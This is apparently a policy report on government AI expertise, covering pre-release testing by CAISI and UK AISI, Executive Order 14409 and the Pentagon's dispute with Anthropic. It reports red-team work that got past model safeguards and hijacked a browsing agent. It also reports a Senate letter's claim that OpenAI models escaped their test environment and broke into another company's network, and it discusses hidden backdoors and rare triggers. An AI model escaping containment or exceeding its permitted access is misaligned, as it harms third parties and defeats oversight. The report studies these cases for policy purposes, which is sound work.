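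The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements come closer to a working partnership. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said it would use the companies' technology and talent to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI systems carry out a series of steps with limited supervision. It hoped the companies would also learn more about what national security agencies need. But the office described its approach as "commercial-first", which means adapting what the companies already sell.

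These were other transaction agreements, the type the Army first used for Future Combat Systems. They are faster to sign and can attract companies that dislike ordinary procurement rules. They also leave out many of the standard protections in a government contract, so officials have to decide which to put back. An official who doesn't know what could go wrong with an AI agent will have trouble choosing the right protections.

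The agreements also gave the Pentagon limited financial influence. The four companies would receive at most $800 million in total, while companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to Stanford University figures that GAO cites. The comparison is rough because the larger figure covers many more companies. Still, a frontier developer is unlikely to change its research plans for a contract worth at most $200 million.

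### From buying a service to directing research

Most agencies get their experience of AI by buying it. Brookings found that contractors had a role in 72 percent of deployed uses with an identified developer, though the Defense Department doesn't have to report its uses.

None of the 13 purchases GAO reviewed was a contract to train a new frontier model. An agency buying a finished service can test it on real examples and switch to a competitor's if it is better, so the audit can't show how well officials would judge unfinished research or decide what a developer should try next.

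The knowledge that helps an agency buy AI may also be the wrong kind for directing a frontier developer. Officials who managed some of the most sophisticated AI systems in the audit told GAO that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. This is plausible if every vendor starts with a good model and the hard part is fitting it to the agency's data, but the hard part of frontier research is making the model.

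A senior GSA official compared the AI market with the early days of search engines and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, both of which Google overtook. Customers can follow this advice by signing short contracts and switching when a better product appears. But a government that directs research has to back an approach before anyone knows which one will succeed, and it may spend years and billions of dollars on the wrong one before finding out.

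A government that has trouble buying a chatbot might still be able to direct a frontier developer, because the people who buy software for a benefits office would not be running a national AI project. A president who considered the project vital could assign the government's best scientists to it and exempt them from the procedures that held FEMA back. But the audit shows that money and urgency are not enough, because Maven had both and its managers still needed several rounds of contracts to learn what to ask for.

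## How well governments can test frontier models

Agencies that buy AI usually see a model only after its release, but government testing centers can sometimes examine it earlier. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let the American center test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, and many of the other leading companies later agreed to do the same.

### From access to report

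Testers first need access to the model. They can use it over the internet like any customer, but companies run separate programs that block dangerous requests, so the results would understate what the model can do. The developer can switch those programs off for a test of raw ability. To test the blocking, the programs stay on and the testers try to get past them, which goes faster if the developer explains how they work.

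Some of the tasks are exam questions with known answers. In others, testers give the model a computer and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and measure how far it gets. Many results need an expert's judgment. A chemist can tell whether a model's instructions for making a poison would work, and a programmer can tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because the test software crashed.

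A careless tester can make a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is, because small choices in the set-up can change the result. When the American center, then called CAISI, tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, math scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt the company had supplied, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Testers usually tell the developer about specific weaknesses in private, because publishing them would help attackers. They may then publish a general assessment. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute (UK AISI) tests models before and after release, and companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards.

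### Tests that changed a product

The clearest examples of a developer making changes after government testing come from 2025. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and use a computer for customers. CAISI found two security flaws that could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. Other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but the testers got around those protections by also tricking the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

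UK AISI spent several months attacking the safeguards meant to keep OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute unpublished details of the safeguards and versions of its models with some of the safeguards removed. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software and retrained some of its filters.

In both cases a government team found something OpenAI's engineers had missed, and OpenAI acted on it without a legal order. OpenAI also wanted to protect its customers from hackers, so the two sides had little to disagree about. OpenAI chose what to tell the public, and a company is more likely to publicize flaws it fixed than advice it rejected. OpenAI changed the product's software and filters, but did not have to train the underlying model differently.

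Repeated attacks may have made safeguards stronger. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, compares two models released six months apart. Testers needed about ten minutes to find a method that reliably got past the first model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to find one for the second. But they found such a method for every system they tested.

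### Checking a company's claims

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two recent Anthropic models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented and compared it with American models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability.

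| Test | Content | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Yes | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | Attacking the software that powers Chrome | Yes | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

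GLM-5.2 came close to the American models on the first two tests but fell far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps secret. It also did significantly worse there than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's claim. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions it has never seen. That may not be the whole explanation, since the gap is also large on ExploitBench, which is public but very difficult.

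CAISI reached a similar result with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. The model did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had left out of its own report. It was about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

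CAISI compares models over time by combining many tests into one score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time, the higher-scoring one should solve it about 91 percent of the time.

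The American government would like Chinese models to look inferior, so its findings deserve some suspicion. But outsiders can repeat the public tests, and CAISI also reported results favorable to GLM-5.2. The model resisted all 31 publicly known attacks that try to make an AI agent obey a stranger's instructions, such as those hidden in an email. A small public team checked a company's claims about its product and found some of them exaggerated, which is the kind of competent evaluation Bell and Kettl had in mind.

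The testing had much less effect on the companies. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to CAISI (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The report came out four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and there is no sign that Moonshot changed its plans. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't fix their copies.

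### When models outgrow the tests

In the joint test, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest publicly released models completed it in six or seven in ten.

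Ten attempts don't measure a success rate very precisely. A model that could complete the attack 30 percent of the time would succeed at most once in about 15 percent of such tests. The network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses if someone gave it a way in.

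The strongest American models pose the opposite problem. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long an expert would take, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, and that they are starting to exceed the limits of the institute's tests. When a model completes every task, testers can't tell how far its ability exceeds what the test requires.

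Someone must then write harder tests, and governments have begun to buy these too. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with the American center. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed its skill in building tests. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even the questions they recognized as potentially dangerous.

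The arrangement lets a few dozen officials cover more subjects than they could alone. But Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. The center's staff need to know enough about chemistry and testing to notice if a contractor's questions are too easy.

### What the nuclear weapons agency knew

Nuclear weapons are one field in which the government knows far more than any AI company. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the laboratories it oversees know which facts would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic doesn't, and the law restricts what the agency may tell it, so the company can't easily block dangerous answers.

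NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting in 2024. After about a year, it gave the company a list of warning signs that separate questions about weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could use it without seeing the secrets behind it. Anthropic would not hand over its customers' conversations, so it generated more than 300 artificial ones for testing. It then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones.

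Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons questions in the test and flagged none of the harmless ones. The company had already started using it on real conversations, where it did flag some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East.

A classifier can raise no false alarms in a small test and still raise many in wide use. Even if half of the 300 conversations were harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless conversations would have had about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them. Among a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, the same classifier would raise 20,000 false alarms.

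Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a more basic objection. If Claude never learned any sensitive nuclear facts, Claude's failure to reveal them is little evidence that NNSA's questions were thorough. This is a fair criticism of the tests of what Claude knows, but it applies less to the classifier, which looks for people trying to build a weapon whether or not the model can help them.

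NNSA specified what it wanted from the classifier and could judge the result, although the same agency had failed to notice that its uranium equipment would not fit in the building. It did this without knowing how to train a language model, because the hard part was nuclear physics. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are probably the other fields where governments could contribute most, because intelligence agencies and defense laboratories have studied both for decades. But only Anthropic can see how the classifier performs on its customers' conversations, so NNSA depends on the company to find out whether the classifier works in practice.

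### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

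The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. The company and the government choose these partners together. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models.

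An earlier draft set the review period at 90 days, but Trump refused to sign it. Thirty days is probably enough for a first look at a model's hacking ability, since UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. But UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted months, and thirty days is short for that kind of work. The designation also depends only on cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology might not qualify. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for the technical work.

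The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished, but did not publish it. The tests and the threshold are secret, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The administration also declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Nobody outside the government and a few companies can therefore say how good the tests are or how many models have gone through them.

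### Orders without a test

The administration restricted models before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models worldwide within hours, according to an August letter from five senators (U.S. Senate, 2026). The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold.

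OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but later that month it released the model to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has in effect become a license. This seems largely right for American companies, because a developer that has just seen a rival lose its best product for 18 days will hesitate to decline a request.

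The government evidently can hold back a model, but it is harder to judge whether it knew when to do so, because it never fully explained its concern about Fable 5. It may have lifted the restrictions because Anthropic fixed a serious problem, or because the problem had been minor all along. The senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated trick for getting past a model's safeguards from an ability that creates unacceptable risk, which a good testing program should enable them to do.

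### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Without outside review, the agency could make a mistake and never find out. The federation wants independent research centers to act as assessors. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that companies can't see or contest the test. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

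The NSA is a good candidate for the job. It probably has more people who can break into well-defended computers than any other part of the government. There is also a reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass or fail published ones. The order also requires the NSA's director to consult CISA and the White House's technology and cyber officials. But these are all government officials, most have less expertise in the subject, and they may defer to the NSA.

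The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because its work includes breaking into foreign computer systems. A model that finds unknown flaws in software would be very useful for that. A few days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their own staff. An agency in that position might care more about getting early access to a model than about making it safe for everyone else. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but because the process is secret, there probably wouldn't be any even if it had.

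### The center stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. CAISI would keep testing models internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's story.

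The pause was not complete, since the reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in July. Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained that even these reports no longer covered censorship and propaganda, which CAISI was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan. By November the center, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported.

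Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible and work alongside the NSA. Published results help other researchers improve their tests and let outsiders catch the center's mistakes. Without publication, developers could still check some of the work on their own models, but customers and academics couldn't. But a detailed report on how well a model attacks computers could show criminals which model to use.

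The center's place in the government was changing too. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. The three senior officials the administration planned in October to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according to Reuters.

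Critics worry that the center will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the president or his allies in the industry. The worry is reasonable, because Cairncross had already helped to stop the center's public reports. A tester who answers to a politician may also learn which results are welcome, even if no one gives an order.

Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Even a very good report won't change a decision about a model if nobody in the White House reads it. NASA's experience gives this argument some support. Engineers who suspected that Columbia's wing was damaged could not get their managers to act, and direct access to senior leaders might have helped them.

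But the Columbia accident investigators recommended an engineering authority independent of the program, rather than moving the engineers closer to its managers. The center could in principle have both closeness and independence, through direct access to the White House and a right to publish its findings. In the second half of 2026, it seemed to be gaining that access but losing the right to publish.

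### What a test before release can miss

American companies may feel that they have to cooperate, but nobody can make Moonshot or Z.ai hand over a model in advance. American companies can also choose how fully to cooperate. CAISI and UK AISI learned a great deal about OpenAI's safeguards because OpenAI told them how they worked. A company that resented the testers could give them the model and nothing else.

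The public models also lag behind what the companies have. For example, in CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5, the best public model in the comparison, scored 40.7 percent. The 30 days in the executive order come before a release to trusted partners, so a developer can use a new model internally for months before the government's review begins.

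A model can do damage before it is released. According to the U.S. Senate letter, OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another company's network, although nobody had told them to. A review before release would have come too late to prevent this. Developers monitor their own unreleased models, but imperfectly.

Government testers also usually see a model after the company has trained it. They can get a filter improved or a launch delayed, but the company has already chosen the data, the training methods and which abilities to prioritize. The UK AI Security Institute has sometimes had earlier or repeated access. It says it received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) after its first test of Mythos Preview.

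Regular tests of checkpoints could show officials that a model was becoming dangerous while there was still time to change its training. The officials would then have to tell the company what to change, but testers usually can't work that out without the developer's help. For example, removing the training that made a model better at hacking might also make it worse at fixing software.

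## What happened when the Pentagon and an AI developer disagreed over terms

Government testers have got developers to fix flaws that both sides wanted fixed, but in early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic do something the company didn't want to do. Two lawsuits put much of their correspondence on the public record, so this is the best-documented attempt by a government to change a frontier developer's conduct. Many of the facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic's employees, but the government didn't challenge most of the technical ones.

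### Two limits in a contract

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.) From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

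According to federal judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), the platform companies agreed to a usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers. The policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack targets by itself. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

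The Pentagon had many chances to read the terms. While they were in force, one of its agencies vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 its AI office signed the agreement worth up to $200 million. The platform companies had accepted the usage policy, so some officials may have used Claude for months without knowing about the limits. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later complained that the company had questioned a use "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service", so he evidently had a view of what they allowed.

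### The ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Amodei made two arguments about the model's behavior, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also held the political opinion that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

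On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. Relations also suffered over the 3 January operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael wrote that such questions made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the technology's use in the operation.

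Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

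Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said the Pentagon's new contract language "made virtually no progress" on either limit, and that Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The following morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

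The attempt to redirect Anthropic was a partial success at best. The company had dropped most of its restrictions during ordinary negotiations, and it kept the remaining two despite the threats. It later estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Anthropic was in court and had reason to estimate high, but the potential loss was clearly much larger than the $200 million contract.

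### What the Pentagon thought Anthropic could do

Michael made the case for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. It was the government's only analysis supporting the decision, and Lin compared the memo's claims with evidence that the government did not rebut.

| Michael's claim | Evidence in the California case |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems |
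| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic added new data | A deployed model does not change, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations |

Lin concluded that the Pentagon's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which Anthropic could easily have corrected if anyone had asked. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. He dropped the claim a week later, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that Anthropic's access to Claude was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would "poison" a future version of the model.

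### Two courts

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that Anthropic did not fall under the law Hegseth had used, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review that designation. The court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work as the government needs. The majority therefore did not have to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

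On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

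### What the Pentagon could not inspect

The majority's main technical argument depended on how Anthropic trains Claude, not on a secret switch. Anthropic trains its values and restrictions into the model, and according to the D.C. Circuit these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Each new version gives the company another chance to shape what Claude will do. The Pentagon could keep an old version it had already tested, but the judges, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, said it could not use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

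This argument is persuasive only if the Pentagon can't find out for itself what a new version will do. If its staff could examine a model's inner workings and rule out a hidden fault, Anthropic's influence over training would matter much less. The staff already test each model by giving it prompts that imitate its intended use and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. The government gave Lin no evidence that these tests were inadequate, so she had no reason to assume they were.

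Such tests catch common faults but often miss rare ones. If a new version mishandles one request in 10,000, testers who try 5,000 typical requests have about a 61 percent chance of never seeing the fault. A saboteur could make a fault even harder to find by choosing a trigger that no tester would think of. More experts would improve the tests but not remove the risk because, as Brookings points out, even developers may not fully understand how their systems reach decisions. Anthropic itself would probably struggle to prove that Claude had no hidden faults.

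The Pentagon is less able to alter a model than to test one. Anthropic hands each model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, so if the Pentagon had its own model trainers and a contract that permitted changes, it might be able to retrain its copy to remove unwanted refusals. But governments employ almost no one who trains frontier models, so the Pentagon would have had to ask another AI company to do most of the work.

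The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and this loss of trust were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A buyer that can't inspect a product can reasonably care whether it trusts the seller, but the Pentagon could inspect the next company's model no better than it could inspect Claude.

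### How hard it was to replace Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its shared platform, the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. One of Anthropic's commercial partners moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. The agencies evidently could manage office tasks without Claude, though this does not show that the replacements worked equally well.

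Claude was harder to remove from military systems. Trump wrote "We don't need it", but his post gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. It was still in use in the war with Iran in April, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Trade associations told the courts that contractors would have to re-engineer products containing Claude and did not always know what to do about work it had helped to produce. The associations opposed the ban, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty.

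The Pentagon may not have known exactly where it was using Claude. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's explanation that Hegseth preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every possible use by each major contractor. A complete list of those uses would have made that examination much cheaper. With one, he could also have removed Claude from weapons systems first and kept it for tasks such as summarizing reports.

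Nobody can tell whether six months would have been enough. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the ban and the designation under the first law, and the administration then allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, PBS reported. That summer, with the six months nearly over, government lawyers argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The designation under the other law remained in force, so the Pentagon still had a reason to prepare to work without Claude.

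The government also wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Hegseth could buy a chatbot from another company, but at the time he may not have had an equally good alternative for finding software flaws.

### Eight companies on the classified networks

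In early May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then owned the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements let the companies deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational purposes", according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026). Eight companies thus accepted roughly the term that Anthropic had refused. GovWin, which advises government contractors, thinks that using several vendors prevents the Pentagon from becoming locked in to one.

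The agreements make it easier for the Pentagon to leave a supplier. If Google demanded new restrictions next year, the Pentagon could move some of the work to OpenAI without first bringing a new company onto its classified networks. But only about three of the eight companies were known for training leading models of their own. Nvidia, for example, mainly makes chips, and Oracle and Amazon mainly rent out computing power.

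Having several models can also make up for some missing expertise. Suppose two models each miss 5 percent of the enemy vehicles in a set of satellite images. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25 percent of the vehicles, and an analyst with no knowledge of machine learning can check every image on which they disagree. But if the same camouflage causes both to miss vehicles, they may miss the same 5 percent, and comparing their results won't reveal the mistakes. Some shared mistakes are likely because developers train their models on similar data by similar methods. Finding them takes people who know how to design a hard test, and more of those people as the number of models grows. The Pentagon had cut its independent testing office roughly in half the year before.

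Switching between developers does little to help the government direct research, because the developers still decide what to build next, and a joint project might merge them into one, leaving no other to switch to.

The way the Pentagon changed suppliers may also have left it less informed. A buyer with few experts needs its suppliers to be frank about what their products can't do, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons. In her dissent from the appeals ruling, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage open debate among the people who understand the technology best. The eight companies may still be candid in private, but each now has a strong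 reason not to warn the Pentagon against using a model for something.

### Ignorance or disagreement?

The Pentagon may have had the right knowledge and failed to get it to the people making the decision, as NASA did before the loss of Columbia. Michael's memo was wrong about basic facts, and the department seems not to have fully known how its contractors used Claude. But the officials who tested each version before deployment almost certainly knew that a deployed model does not change. Under the Pentagon's rules, the under secretary for intelligence is supposed to write the risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and said that his office had the necessary expertise.

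The memo may also be poor evidence of what anyone believed. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and Lin thought its reasons were a pretext. If she was right, its mistakes show that someone needed a justification quickly, and Michael's friendly email two days later is easier to understand.

Disagreement about values and power explains the start of the dispute much better. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, and learning more about Claude could not have settled whether a private company should be able to forbid a lawful military operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, even a general who fully understood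 Claude might object to having to make that call.

Part of the disagreement was technical, and experts could have narrowed it. Amodei said his proposals came from knowing how Anthropic's models behave and fail. The Pentagon could have tested whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. If Claude had done badly, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting a limit on that use until a better version was available. If Claude had done well, Anthropic would have had to defend the limit on moral grounds alone. The dispute over surveillance would have been harder to settle by testing, because much of it was about what the law ought to allow.

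More expertise would therefore probably not have prevented the dispute, but it could have given Hegseth better choices once Anthropic refused. He could have kept the version his testers had approved, required each new version to pass harder tests, and removed Claude only from systems where a refusal could cost lives. He probably would not have chosen any of these, since he had already told Anthropic that no vendor would have a veto.

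## Whether governments could close the gap

More expertise would have given the Pentagon better choices in its dispute with Anthropic, and a government has several ways to get it. It can hire specialists permanently or for a few years, borrow them from research centers or from industry, train models of its own, or ask AI models for advice. A good employee can help with all three tasks (specifying, evaluating and redirecting), but AI companies pay much more than governments do.

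### What a specialist costs

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, sets out the limits on US federal pay in 2025. Most federal staff could earn a salary of no more than $195,200, or up to $250,600 with bonuses. Higher pay required special approval for a critical position. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, or roughly $193,000.

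Anthropic had to disclose its staff costs when it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts them at $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026.

| Employer | Annual amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US government, most staff | Up to $195,200 | Salary, 2025 |
| US government, usual maximum | Up to $250,600 | Salary and bonuses, 2025 |
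| UK AISI | Up to about $193,000 | Advertised pay for technical staff |
| AI companies | Over $500,000 | Median pay of software engineers, cited by Mahmood |
| Anthropic | About $1.28 million | Average cost per employee, including stock, benefits and payroll taxes |

Anthropic's average covers all 5,300 employees, including lawyers and salespeople, so the company probably spends more on a typical researcher. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion. Without the stock, the average would still be around $450,000 a year.

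Suppose the US government hired 150 AI specialists, somewhat more than UK AISI's technical staff. At $400,000 each, enough for a salary near the federal maximum plus benefits and overhead, they would cost $60 million a year. At $1.5 million each, a little above Anthropic's average, they would cost $225 million. The American testing center, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, so the cheaper team would cost six times its budget and the more expensive one more than 22 times. Even the cheaper team would cost more than Congress last gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, for all its AI work. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more, puts that amount at $55 million.

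Neither amount is large for a national government. Raising the roof of the uranium building at Y-12 cost $540 million, enough to pay all 150 people at the higher rate for more than two years.

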